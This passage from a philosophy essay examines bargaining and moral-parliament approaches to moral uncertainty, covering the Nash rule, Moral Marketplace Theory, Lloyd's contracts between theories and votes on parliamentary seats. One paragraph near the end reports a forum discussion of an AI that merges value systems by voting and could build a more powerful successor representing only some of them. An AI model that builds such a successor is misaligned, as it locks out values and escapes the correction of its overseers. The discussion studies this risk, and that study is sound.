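where $E[u_i]$ is the option's expected value on theory *i*, taken over ordinary chances such as coin tosses. The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the sum favours an even spread of gains between the theories. A lottery provides an even spread in expectation. When the coin lands, the expectation gives way to a single outcome, in which one theory has the whole gain and the other has none.

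The Nash rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom holds that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and a third option is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A. It follows that if A and B are equally good, any lottery between them is as good as either. Under the Nash rule, such a lottery can be strictly better than both. The axiom is about rankings and the rule only determines choices, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt read "at least as good" as "permissible to choose from the pair".

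Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the resulting preference for lotteries suspicious for another reason. James wants to divide his charity budget between reducing poverty and helping animals, because he is unsure how to weigh one against the other. Bargaining with the anti-utopia disagreement point seems to support him, since it recommends a split in proportion to his credences if each theory values every dollar equally. But it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget just as highly, and they doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as happy with the coin.

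The two methods also differ in that James has nothing left to decide once he has paid both charities, but still has the whole budget after the coin lands. Even splitting the budget settles the matter only if he makes both payments together. Suppose he has $100 and equal credences, and he first sends $50 to the poverty charity. He then bargains afresh over the other $50, which gives the poverty charity another $25. If he bargains again before paying anyone else, it gets $12.50 more. If he continues like this, nearly all the money goes to the poverty charity, although every bargain called for an even split.

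Economists had argued about repeated coin tosses long before anyone applied bargaining to moral theories. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. The child who loses reminds her that she preferred a toss to giving the treat to the other child, and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

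Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe Machina's answer as a way of deriving later preferences from earlier ones. The mother still counts the risk the child has already borne, so her preferences after the toss always agree with her plan. Machina adds that anyone who accuses her of inconsistency has assumed separability, which she rejects. Gul and Lantto quote this reply in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) and find it quite compelling.

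How much dynamic consistency demands therefore depends on whether past risks count. Dekel and colleagues list a range of results. On Machina's, dynamic consistency places no restriction on preferences, while on those of Peter Hammond and others, only expected utility maximisers satisfy it. On Gul and Lantto's intermediate result, a dynamically consistent agent never ranks a lottery between two options above both or below both. The Nash rule violates this condition too, so of these positions, only Machina's allows an agent who follows the rule to be dynamically consistent.

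Dekel and colleagues also point out a harder case, in which the person prefers one option to the other but still likes the toss best. The Nash rule can produce this case. Suppose that the agent has equal credence in two theories, and that option A gains 5 on the first and 2 on the second, while B gains 2 and 4. The products are 10 for A and 8 for B, but the best lottery gives A a two-thirds chance and has a product of about 10.7. If the lottery picks B, the agent has reason to hold it again. If she can't, she will take A, so she never carries out the part of the plan that favours B.

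People have a good reason to abide by the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a second toss would be unfair, because it would leave the first winner with an overall chance of only one quarter and the loser with three quarters. They also think that a fair chance benefits the person who has it, even if they lose, and that a decider who ignores the result takes this benefit away.

The first part of this argument also applies to Jenny. A plan to toss again whenever the homeless people win gives one theory three quarters of its possible gain and the other theory one quarter. The product of these shares is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for a single toss, so the rule rejects a second toss in advance. Yet it recommends one after the homeless people win the first.

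The second part doesn't apply to moral theories. Robbie and Bobbie can complain of unfair treatment, but a moral theory gets no benefit from having had a chance of determining where the money goes. If Jenny abides by the coin, it can only be because she values the lottery as a whole, including the outcome she now knows the coin has ruled out. Valuing this is coherent, but it is hard to see why someone who wants to do what is right would care about it.

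Bradley and Stefánsson observe that a decider like this should also avoid learning how the coin landed until she has fixed what will happen on each result. She therefore has reason to turn down free information, which someone who follows MEC at a fixed exchange rate never has. Jenny could easily bind herself by telling her bank, before she tosses the coin, to pay one recipient on heads and the other on tails.

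### Plans an agent can decide on

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant try to answer the small-worlds objection. Their rule, Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each moral theory a share of the agent's resources and a representative who may trade with the others. The Nash solution determines the terms of any contract between representatives, and the disagreement point is what would happen if each spent their own share. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) describes a forerunner of the rule.

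In one of their examples, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. The first theory's representative would fund fertility treatment and the second's would fund contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives think bed nets do some good. Suppose spending all the money on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, spending it all on contraception is worth the reverse, and spending it all on nets is worth 3 on both. Then each representative gets 0 if they spend separately and 3 if they agree to a contract to buy nets.

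The theories' representatives can also make contracts when a lottery between the theories would otherwise decide. In another example, the agent can save some giraffes, which is worth 10 on both theories, or some canaries, which is worth 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second. A third option saves some of each and is worth 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second. The lottery is worth only 15 and 7.5, so the representatives agree in advance on the third option.

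In response to Jenny's case, Kaczmarek and colleagues deny that the size of the model is arbitrary. People use a rule like theirs to decide what to do, so the options should be the plans the agent can decide on at that moment. They call this decisionism and credit it to the philosopher Brian Hedden. No one can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the model is nearly always smaller than the grandest one. But almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. If the representatives agree on no contract, the lottery between their favourite combinations is worth 0 to each. The compromise is worth 9 to each, so it is the only permissible option.

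This is a reasonable answer for a single moment, but it doesn't cover Tuesday. By then Jenny can only decide about the money, so the representatives have nothing to trade. The version of the theory with a lottery has her toss a coin, so she ends up with the same (−0.5, 9.5).

The version without a lottery, in which the agent takes whichever option would be most likely to win it, removes the repeated tosses. With credences of exactly 1/2 the two options are tied, so she may carry out her plan but doesn't have to. Any imbalance breaks the tie. Suppose her credence in the common-sense theory is 0.51. On Monday the compromise is still the best contract. On Tuesday the homeless support would have a 51 per cent chance of winning the lottery, so she has to choose it and ends with (−10, 10). The lapse now loses 19 units on the utilitarian theory, twice as much as with the coin.

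Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe contracts only within one choice situation, and their theory gives each representative a share of whatever resources the agent has to allocate in that situation. James's instalments go wrong under this rule just as they do under the anti-utopia version. A defender could reply that Monday's contract is still in force on Tuesday, since contracts between people last beyond the day they are signed. Lasting contracts and lasting property would solve both problems, but what Jenny ought to do on Tuesday would then depend on her history as well as her options, which again violates separability. It would also be unclear what happens to a contract when her credences change.

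Much depends on what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, a question Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant deliberately leave open. If forming an intention is enough, Jenny can decide on the compromise on Monday, but she will then abandon it. If the decision has to settle what she will do, her options on Monday depend on which rule she will follow on Tuesday. Someone who always bargains afresh doesn't have the compromise among her options, and the advice for her is to toss a coin over whether to kill someone.

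The advice also changes with how far ahead the agent can settle her conduct. Suppose that on Wednesday Jenny will have to choose whether to kill 21 people to save 31 others. On the utilitarian theory this would be better by 10 units, the number of extra lives saved. On the common-sense theory it would be worse by 399, if each killing counts for 19 units as before. Her credences are 1/2 each. Moral Marketplace Theory, in its lottery version, then gives the following advice for Monday:

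| Decisions she can settle on Monday | Advice for Monday |
|---|---|
| Monday's only | Toss a coin |
| Monday's and Tuesday's | Let the two die |
| All three | Kill the one |

In the last row, each theory's worst combination of the three choices is worth 0. Its best is worth 30 on the utilitarian theory and 419 on the common-sense one, so the lottery between the representatives is worth 15 and 209.5. If the representatives agree that Jenny will kill the one on Monday, fund the extinction work on Tuesday and refuse to kill the 21 on Wednesday, the agreement is worth 20 and 399. This improves on the lottery by 5 and 189.5, for a product of about 948. If she lets the two die on Monday and does the same on the other days, the improvements are 4 and 208.5, for a product of 834. No other combination or lottery gives a higher product than the first agreement.

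The common-sense representative has so much to gain on Wednesday that one more killing on Monday reduces its total gain by less than a tenth, while raising the utilitarian representative's by a quarter. The Nash product depends on these proportions, so the extra killing increases it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's anti-utopia point gives the same result by a smaller margin, with products of 7,980 and 7,942. Under MEC at a one-to-one rate, Jenny lets the two die in all three rows, because the choices on Tuesday and Wednesday don't affect Monday's.

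Advice can reasonably depend on what an agent can do later. For example, whether someone should agree to review a manuscript depends on whether she will write the review. But in every row, Jenny has the same two options on Monday, with the same effects on the three people involved. She also has the same beliefs about morality and knows about the same future choices. Only the number of those choices she can settle in advance differs, and the advice changes twice as that number goes from one to three.

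There is no reason to expect the advice to settle as Jenny plans further ahead, since a fourth choice with large enough stakes could reverse it again. An agent that could fix all its later conduct in advance would get the advice of the grandest model, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider impractical for humans. If Jenny found a way on Sunday to bind herself for the rest of the week, the rule would recommend a killing that it would otherwise have left to a coin toss.

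## Deals between theories after the evidence has changed

Jenny's deal failed on Tuesday because nothing bound the theories to it. Lloyd's 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* lets contracts between theories carry over from one choice to the next. The question is then what happens to a contract if the agent learns something before both sides have done their part.

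As in the later Moral Marketplace Theory, the theories' representatives own the agent's resources in proportion to her credences in those theories, and they may trade. The agent ought to carry out their combined purchases and contracts. Each representative is certain that their own theory is true.

The two proposals set the terms of a contract differently. Lloyd avoids the Nash solution because it assumes that every theory values a lottery by its expectation. His alternative, Position Maximin, first lists the outcomes that every representative likes at least as much as having no contract. It then drops any outcome that could be replaced by one that is better for some representative and worse for none. Each representative scores an outcome by the fraction of the remaining list that they like no more than that outcome, and the rule picks the outcome whose lowest score is highest. If the list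 is a line between two representatives' favourites, the rule picks the midpoint.

### Priorities and Risk

In the case Priorities, an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She can spend 100 units of money on D or E now, and will have another 100 to spend on E or F later. If *d*, *e* and *f* are the total amounts spent on D, E and F, the result is worth 10*d* + 2*e* + *f* according to T1 and *d* + 2*e* + 10*f* according to T2.

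Without a contract, T1's representative spends 50 on D and later 50 on E, while T2's spends 50 on E and later 50 on F. The result is worth 10 × 50 + 2 × 100 + 50 = 750 according to each theory. If T2's representative instead spends its 50 on D now, in return for a promise that T1's will spend its 50 on F later, the agent spends 100 on D and 100 on F. That is worth 10 × 100 + 100 = 1,100 according to each theory.

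The contract in Risk depends on an uncertain event. The agent has the same credences and 100 units to spend now on G or H. She has a 20 per cent chance of receiving another 100 to spend on I or J. T1's values are 2*g* + *h* + *i* − 16*j* and T2's are *g* + 2*h* − 6*i* + *j*, so J is much worse on T1 than I is on T2. Without a contract, the expected value is 0 on T1 and 100 on T2.

Both theories do better if T1's representative gives up its half of the first payment, so that all of it goes on H, and T2's representative promises in return that more than half of any second payment will go on I. T1 gains if at least 64.71 units go on I, and T2 gains if at most 85.71 do. The contract sets the amount midway, at 75.21, and the expected values rise to 35.71 and 114.71. Lloyd compares this to insurance, with T2's representative as the insurer.

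Suppose the second payment arrives. The agent could spend 75.21 units on I, as agreed, which Lloyd calls the Obvious Response. He rejects this in favour of the Nonobvious Response, which is to follow the contract the representatives would have made if the agent had known at the start what she knows now. If the second payment had been certain, T1's representative would have needed at least 52.94 units on I and T2's would have accepted at most 57.14, so Lloyd concludes that the agent should spend the midpoint, 55.04. Otherwise, he argues, T1 would benefit from her earlier ignorance, and she would be "governed by the dead hand of her past evidence".

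This is an odd thing to say about insurance. An insurer who had known that the house would burn down would have charged far more for the policy, but that doesn't entitle the insurer to pay out less after the fire. The expected values at the start show what the recalculation costs:

| What the agent does | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no contract | 0 | 100 |
| Makes the contract and honours it | 35.71 | 114.71 |
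| Makes the contract and recalculates if the money arrives | −32.86 | 142.94 |
| Foresees the recalculation, so doesn't trade at the start | 17.14 | 92.94 |

In the third row, T1's representative pays the full premium for a smaller payout, and T1 does worse than with no contract. The fourth row follows from Lloyd's view that the contracts fix what the agent ought to do later even if she failed to do her part earlier. The second payment would therefore be split 55.04 to 44.96 whatever she did with the first, and a representative who knew this would have no reason to give anything up at the start. Both theories then lose about 20 units compared with a contract the agent honours.

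Lloyd keeps the agent out of the fourth row by stipulating that the representatives believe all contracts about later choices will be rigorously enforced. The model depends on this false belief, just as Bostrom's parliament depends on a false belief among its delegates. The stipulation leaves the agent in the third row, where she has lapsed. She knew from the start that the money might come, and the contract already covered that event.

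### When credence falls before the second payment

Lloyd treats changes in moral credence in the same way. At each choice, the agent models all the choices she has faced so far as if she had always had her present credences and evidence. She then does what the contracts in that model prescribe for the current choice. In his example, an agent who has come to reject a theory should not let it keep extensive influence through an old contract, since her past credences would then govern her present choices.

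He doesn't work through a case with numbers, but we can adapt Priorities to make one. The agent has spent the first payment on D, as T1 wanted. Before the second payment arrives, she reads an argument that lowers her credence in T2 from 0.5 to 0.1. T2's representative has kept its side of the contract but has not yet received its 100 units of F.

If her credence in T2 had always been 0.1, its representative would have owned 10 units of each payment. Without a contract, the result would have been worth 1,110 on T1 and 390 on T2. Any efficient contract would put all of the first payment into D. Moving a unit of the second payment from E to F lowers the value on T1 by 1 and raises it on T2 by 8. T2's representative would therefore have wanted at least 11.25 units of F, and T1's would have agreed to at most 90. The midpoint is about 50.6, so she should buy roughly half of the F promised under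 the old contract.

So Lloyd's rule reduces the debt but doesn't cancel it. If the representatives bargained again from scratch over the second payment alone, with the unravelling seen in Jenny's case, T2 would get only its 10 units. An agent who maximised expected choiceworthiness at a one-to-one exchange rate would buy no F, since a unit of F would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 and a unit of E would score 2.

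Whether she should honour the contract depends partly on whether the representatives could have seen the argument coming. Suppose they knew that she would read something between the payments, and that it would move her credence in T2 to 0.1 or to 0.9, with equal chances. As in Gustafsson's cases, the news is likelier to favour a theory if the theory is true. If T1 is true, there is a 90 per cent chance that the news supports T1, and likewise for T2. The theory-conditional expectations are then:

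| Plan | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| D now, then F whatever the news | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| D now, then F only if the news favours T2, otherwise E | 1,190 | 1,020 |
| D now, then Lloyd's recalculated amount of F | 1,144.4 | 1,060.5 |
| No contract, and each theory spends its current share | 782 | 1,006 |

Every kind of contract in the table is better on both theories than no contract, but the best kind differs between them. T2's representative is 90 per cent sure that the news will be good for T2, so it expects to control most of the second payment anyway and has little reason to help T1 now unless the promise is strong. With the last row as the disagreement point, the gains from the first plan are 318 and 94. The product of these gains is larger than for any other plan, so the Nash solution is to buy F whatever the news.

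This seems a good answer to the complaint about dead hands, at least when the agent foresaw that her credences might change. The representatives would have allowed for the news and still agreed to a contract that ignores it. Honouring the contract loses 100 units on T1, out of at most 1,200, and gains 800 on T2. But if the argument introduces a theory she had never thought of, no plan could have provided for it, so dynamic consistency gives her no guidance.

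### A small universe

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, raised a harder version of the problem in 2014. Some moral theories, such as total utilitarianism, give enormous weight to how many lives the universe could eventually support. Physicists once thought it might support unlimited computation, and so perhaps unlimited numbers of minds. The best current guess is that it can support only on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations.

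Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, at a time when both think the universe is equally likely to be small or vast. They could agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if it turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. Tom accepts these unequal terms because money matters much more to him in a vast universe.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same kind of deal. Those who care about astronomical numbers of lives would give up votes in a small universe in return for votes in a vast one. If the agent then learned that her universe is small, delegates who care little about its long-term future would control her parliament. Dai reports still caring about that future, and asks whether one should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

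The result can be extreme. Suppose an agent has $100 to give and equal credence in two theories. On the first theory, a dollar spent on the long-term future is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a vast one. On the second, a dollar spent on people alive today is worth 1 in either universe. Each theory assigns no value to the other's cause, and the two kinds of universe are equally likely.

If the agent always splits her money equally, the expected value is 25,025 on the future-oriented theory and 50 on the present-oriented one. With a contract, she gives everything to present people if the universe is small, and about $75 to the future and $25 to present people if it is vast. This raises the expected values to about 37,500 and 62.5. Position Maximin and the Nash solution both give these terms, and replacing 1,000 with a much larger number hardly changes them. But if she then learns that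 the universe is small, she gives nothing to the future, even though she has credence 1/2 in the future-oriented theory.

Lloyd's recalculation removes this result. If the agent had always known that her universe was small, the representatives would have had nothing to trade, so she should split the $100 equally. But she would also recalculate in a vast universe and split the money equally there. The expected values then fall back to 25,025 and 50, so both theories lose all their gains from the contract. In Risk, when the agent foresaw the recalculation, T1 kept about half of its gain, while T2 ended up worse off than with no contract.

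It is hard for an agent who updates by Bayes' rule to limit the recalculation to cases where the old evidence was misleading, while honouring contracts about ordinary chances, such as whether a payment arrives. When she gave each kind of universe a probability of 1/2, she was already allowing for the possibility that her evidence was misleading, and the representatives knew about that possibility when they made the contract.

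A total utilitarian might also resist the argument at an earlier stage. Dai grants this in a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, while looking for things such a person could care about beyond the resources of our own universe. An agent who never held a moral parliament has no earlier plan to follow. Treating her as bound requires a stronger principle than dynamic consistency, such as updateless decision theory, under which she should follow whatever policy would have been best before she learned anything.

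### Which news should change a deal

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent, such as a robot, that acts for two people with different values and possibly different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person and no worse for the other, judged by each person's own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it always maximises a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, where each person's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed.

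In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and the robot in effect settles a bet between them. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if both parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

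If the two people share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change. The theories in Risk and in the small universe likewise agree about the chances, so their weights should not change in response to empirical news, however surprising.

Moral news is different because moral theories make different predictions about it. Hänni and Popper (2023), in the draft paper *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, treat moral intuition as an unreliable measuring device. A theory that gives animals no moral weight would predict that someone who kills an animal feels no guilt, while a theory that gives them weight would predict some guilt. Hänni and Popper assume that the theories agree on all empirical matters, and prove that a Pareto-optimal plan then multiplies each theory's weight only by the probability that theory gave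 to the agent's intuitions so far.

These are the changes that Bayes' rule makes to credences. A policy that meets the condition therefore maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate, although Hänni and Popper point out that the theorem lets the agent break ties as she likes. They also warn against counting the same evidence twice. Someone who feels that eating meat at dinner is wrong, and later feels the same about eating it as a midnight snack, has learned little from the second intuition.

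So a deal can stay in force after empirical news and still let the agent's choices depend on moral news, and an agent who follows it will be dynamically consistent. In the altered Priorities case, she buys F whatever the news if one unit on T2 counts for between 1.125 and 8 units on T1. If it counts for less than 1.125 units, but not close to zero, she buys F only when the news favours T2. She can carry out either plan and never has reason to reconsider it.

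An agent might instead keep her contracts through all empirical news but recalculate them in Lloyd's way when her moral credences change. After news that lowers her credence in T2 to 0.1, the recalculated contract has T1's representative giving up 1 unit on T1 for every 8 gained on T2. If a further option offers 8.5 units on T2 for 1 on T1, the representatives will include it in the contract, because T2 gains more for each unit lost on T1. After news that raises her credence in T2 to 0.9, the positions are reversed, and the representatives will accept a loss of 1 unit on T2 for a gain of 8.5 on T1.

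If T1 is true, accepting both offers has an expected value of −0.9 + 0.85 = −0.05, because there is a 0.9 chance that the news favours T1 and she loses 1 unit, and a 0.1 chance that it favours T2 and she gains 8.5. The expected value is the same if T2 is true. She would therefore do better on both theories if she turned both offers down and left everything else as it was. The recalculation changes the exchange rate slightly each time her credences move, and this is enough to bring back the problem that My Favourite Theory had in Case Two.

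An agent could also keep every contract and ignore moral news. She would carry out her plans, but she would turn down bets that every representative wants to make. In Lloyd's example, the agent can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which of two theories is true. Without the oracle, the representatives would agree on a compromise worth 900 on each theory. With it, the true theory would control all the money and get 1,000. Each representative is certain that the oracle will endorse their own theory, so each would pay up to 100 for the answer, as an agent who maximised expected choiceworthiness would. The oracle is worth nothing to an agent who sticks to the compromise whatever it tells her.

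The consistent position still faces Dai's puzzle. In the vast universe, the contract splits the $100 between the two causes, so the last dollar spent on each must count equally. Since a dollar for the future is worth 1,000 units there, one unit on the future-oriented theory must count for a thousandth of a unit on the present-oriented one. That rate stays fixed whatever the agent learns about the size of the universe, and at that rate the future gets nothing in a small universe.

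She would get a similar rate, about 1 to 707, from variance normalisation over the four plans that give all or nothing to the future in each kind of universe. With a one-to-one rate, she would give everything to the future in a vast universe and be indifferent in a small one. So an agent who finds the deal absurd can stay consistent by rejecting the rate it implies, but only if she does so before she learns which universe she is in. If she changes the rate because the universe turned out to be small, she does what Lloyd recommends and loses the gains from trade.

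## A moral parliament decides whether its seats should follow new arguments

Lloyd's representatives could exchange promises about money, but they could not change their own shares, which always followed the agent's current credences. The delegates in a moral parliament might want to vote on whether their seats should follow her credences. Suppose the agent will soon hear an argument that will raise her credence in one theory and lower it in another. Before she hears it, the delegates could vote to keep their present seats however her credences change. Whether they would do this depends on how their votes determine decisions, how much they value a seat and what they expect the argument to show.

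### How the parliament works

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the model that Bostrom sketched in 2009. In the simplest version, a theory gets one of a hundred delegates for each percentage point of credence the agent has in it. Delegates can trade votes, propose new options before a vote, or agree to support a compromise.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates represent a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, and they favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty represent a version that also counts pigs but not clams, and they favour the linguine. Ten represent one that counts all animals, and they favour the curry. The last twenty represent an absolute ban on pork and accept either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory recommends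 the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose the curry, because sixty delegates would bargain against the pie and ten against the clams, but nobody strongly objects to the curry. They can't calculate the outcome, because the example doesn't specify how much is at stake under each theory.

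Bostrom's delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, and Newberry and Ord call this kind of lottery proportional-chances voting. An option with 10 per cent of the votes would have a 10 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority has reason to offer a small minority something for its votes. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord let the option with the most votes win, because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that nearly every delegate rejects. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually realise there was no lottery, but they think we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

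They also argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC can't. Suppose that two theories have fifty delegates each, and that option A is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while B is worth the reverse. MEC never selects a compromise worth 4 on both theories, whatever the exchange rate. Delegates who value lotteries by their expectation would reject it too, because each side expects 5 from voting for its favourite. They would agree on a compromise worth 6 on both, which MEC selects only if a unit on one theory is worth between two thirds and one and a half units on the other.

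Newberry and Ord set aside most questions about when the parliament sits, including when "moral elections are held", and treat it as already in session whenever a decision comes up. They recommend convening it for decisions that have real moral stakes and fairly clear options. They also consider a parliament that meets only once, to settle everything the agent will ever do. This would avoid sequences like Jenny's, but they think it would be too complex to give much practical guidance. The seats in such a parliament would reflect the agent's credences on a single day, and later arguments would matter only if the delegates had provided for them.

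### A motion to fix the seats

We can let Newberry and Ord's moral parliament vote on its own seats, though they don't do this. Suppose that two theories have fifty delegates each, and the agent is about to hear an argument that will leave her with credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in the other. She thinks the argument is equally likely to favour either theory. The delegates can fix the seats at fifty each permanently or let them follow her credences.

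To vote, the delegates need to know what a share of the seats is worth. If a share is worth only its chance of winning a vote, its value is proportional to its size. But a delegation that can trade votes will first secure the issues it cares about most, so each extra seat is probably worth less than the last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the seats is worth half as much as all of them.

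| How the delegates forecast | Expected share if seats follow credence | Value if seats follow credence | Value if seats are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled expectation | 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| Theory-conditional expectation | 0.52 | 0.718 | 0.707 |

In the first row, the delegates use the agent's overall credences. If the seats follow new arguments, each side is equally likely to get 0.6 or 0.4 of them, so the expected value is (√0.6 + √0.4)/2, or 0.704. A fixed half has a value of √0.5, or 0.707, so all hundred delegates vote to fix the seats.

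In the second row, each delegate supposes that their own theory is true, so the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, as in Gustafsson's Case Two. Each delegate expects a share of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, with an expected value of 0.6√0.6 + 0.4√0.4 = 0.718, and all hundred vote to let the seats follow the argument.

In both rows the vote is unanimous, so the voting rule makes no difference. The margins are small because the argument is weak. If it were decisive and moved the agent's credence to 1 or 0, letting the seats follow would be worth 0.5 by the first method and 1 by the second. So the stronger an argument is, the more reason delegates who use the pooled expectation have to protect themselves against it.

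Delegates who each assume their own theory is true all expect to gain seats, although only one side can. The gain they expect in their theory's share equals the variance of the agent's future credence in the theory divided by her present credence in it, which here is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. This formula holds for any news, so the expected gain is never negative.

Heloise's box is a reason to prefer the second method, because what the argument will show depends on which theory is true, as do the contents of her box. If the delegates use the pooled expectation, they adopt a plan that each theory, conditional on its own truth, ranks below another available plan. If a share of the seats means a share of the agent's money, either theory would do better with seats that keep following the agent's credences, even if this cost as much as 2.9 per cent of the money.

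Delegates who assume their own theories are true could do better still by amending the motion. If the favoured theory got 69 seats after the argument and the other got 31, the value according to each theory would be 0.721. The seats would then move further than the agent's credences. If value were instead the logarithm of the share of seats, the best deal would match the seats to her credences exactly.

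These results also depend on how quickly the returns to extra seats diminish. Suppose half of the seats is enough to achieve everything a theory values, so that losing seats hurts but gaining them doesn't help. Letting the seats follow new arguments is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46, against 0.5 for fixing them, so the delegates fix the seats even though each supposes their own theory true. If the value of a share is instead −1 divided by its size, the two options are worth exactly the same.

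A later session of the parliament can repeal a vote to fix the seats. After the argument, a parliament seated according to the agent's current credences has sixty delegates for one theory, and they would vote for repeal. The delegates who fixed the seats knew this could happen, so the repeal is a lapse. Those using the pooled expectation would have given up about 1 per cent of the agent's money to prevent it. To do so in practice, the agent would have to change the rule that allots the seats.

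### Simple majority rule

Now suppose the delegates know that the majority gets its way on everything. The agent has credence 0.55 in T1 and 0.45 in T2, and an argument will move her credence in T1 to either 0.65 or 0.45, with equal chances. T1's delegates are certain to keep control if the seats are fixed now. If the seats follow her credences, their chance of keeping control is 0.5 by the pooled method. Supposing T1 true, it is 0.65 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.59. T2's delegates, supposing T2 true, have a chance of about 0.61 of taking control if the seats follow her credences, and none if the seats are fixed. T1's delegates therefore vote to fix the seats and T2's vote against, so the motion passes by 55 votes to 45.

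Stronger evidence doesn't change the vote. If the argument could move the agent's credence in T1 to 0.95 or 0.15, T1's delegates would still give themselves only an 86 per cent chance of keeping control. They already decide everything, so they have nothing to gain from any argument. They are indifferent only if they are certain of T1 and the argument is certain to be right.

Newberry and Ord describe My Favourite Theory as a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. If the seats are fixed, the largest party never changes, so an agent who started out favouring T1 would still have to follow it after losing nearly all her credence in it.

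The same delegates vote differently if they believe that motions are decided by proportional-chances voting. Suppose that delegates value a share of the seats by the chance of winning it gives them, and that each assumes their own theory is true. T1's delegates then expect their share to rise from 0.55 to about 0.568, and T2's expect theirs to rise from 0.45 to about 0.472, so everyone votes to let the seats follow new arguments. Later motions will still go to the option with the most votes, so T1's delegates have an even chance, by the agent's credences, of losing control they didn't know they had. Newberry and Ord introduce the false belief to encourage compromise, but it also keeps the agent open to new arguments. It isn't sufficient alone, because delegates who use the pooled expectation and have diminishing returns to seats still vote to fix them.

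A more drastic motion would give some theories no seats at all. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion thread, includes a report from two workshops about an AI that combines several value systems by something like voting and is building a more powerful successor. The AI could build a successor that represents only some of these value systems, which those included would support and those left out would oppose. Participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. The alternative was a special rule for successors, which seemed hard to define without loopholes.

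A reply in the thread compares this to forming an irreversible majority bloc, and suggests that it might help if delegates believed a lottery weighted by votes decided the outcome. Suppose T1's 55 delegates and T2's 45 each propose to take every seat for ever. If they expect a lottery and value a share of the seats at its square root, the contest is worth 0.55 to T1's delegates and 0.45 to T2's, while keeping the present seats is worth about 0.74 and 0.67. Both sides would therefore rather agree never to make such proposals. The reply adds that some delegates might not sign if they expected a chance to lock the others out first. If the agreement failed, T1's delegates would win outright, because the proposal with the most votes actually wins.

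### Would the theories' delegates oppose learning?

The vote on seats bears on the objection that all bargaining models undervalue moral information. An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate never has reason to turn down free evidence. But in a bargaining model where a theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it, the theory's representative may oppose an inquiry that could lower that credence.

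Plant raises this problem for his own proposal. A philanthropist has credence 0.4 in a theory that gives priority to AI safety and 0.6 in one that gives priority to poverty. She can allocate her money now or study more moral philosophy first, and she suspects that studying would leave her with credence 0.5 in each. If she is right, the sub-agent for poverty would lose by her studying and the one for AI safety would gain. (Plant's text has them the wrong way round.) Plant leaves open whether one would overpower the other, or whether the one in favour of studying would spend its own share of her time on philosophy. He also reports Patrick Kaczmarek's suggestion that the sub-agents would look for non-moral information that might persuade the others to support their priorities.

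As it stands, the example is not a fair test, because someone who expects to have credence 0.5 after studying should have it already. Suppose instead that studying is equally likely to raise her credence in the first theory to 0.5 and to lower it to 0.3. If the sub-agents use the pooled expectation and value money in proportion to its amount, they are indifferent to whether she studies. If each assumes its own theory is true, the first expects its share to rise from 0.4 to 0.425, and the second expects a rise from 0.6 to about 0.617. Both then want her to study, and the first would give up about 6 per cent of the money for it and the second about 3 per cent.

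An agent who followed MEC, and counted a dollar for the right cause equally on both theories, would have no reason to study, even for free, because she could give everything to poverty whichever way her credences moved. So moral information can also be worth more under a bargaining model than under MEC, because the bargaining model adjusts the split after every change in credence.

Plant suggests adding some undecided sub-agents, so that moral information is valuable because it helps them form a view. In the majority case, if six of T1's 55 delegates were undecided, the 49 committed ones couldn't fix the seats alone. But undecided delegates still have to weigh the theories somehow in the meantime, which is the problem the parliament was supposed to solve.

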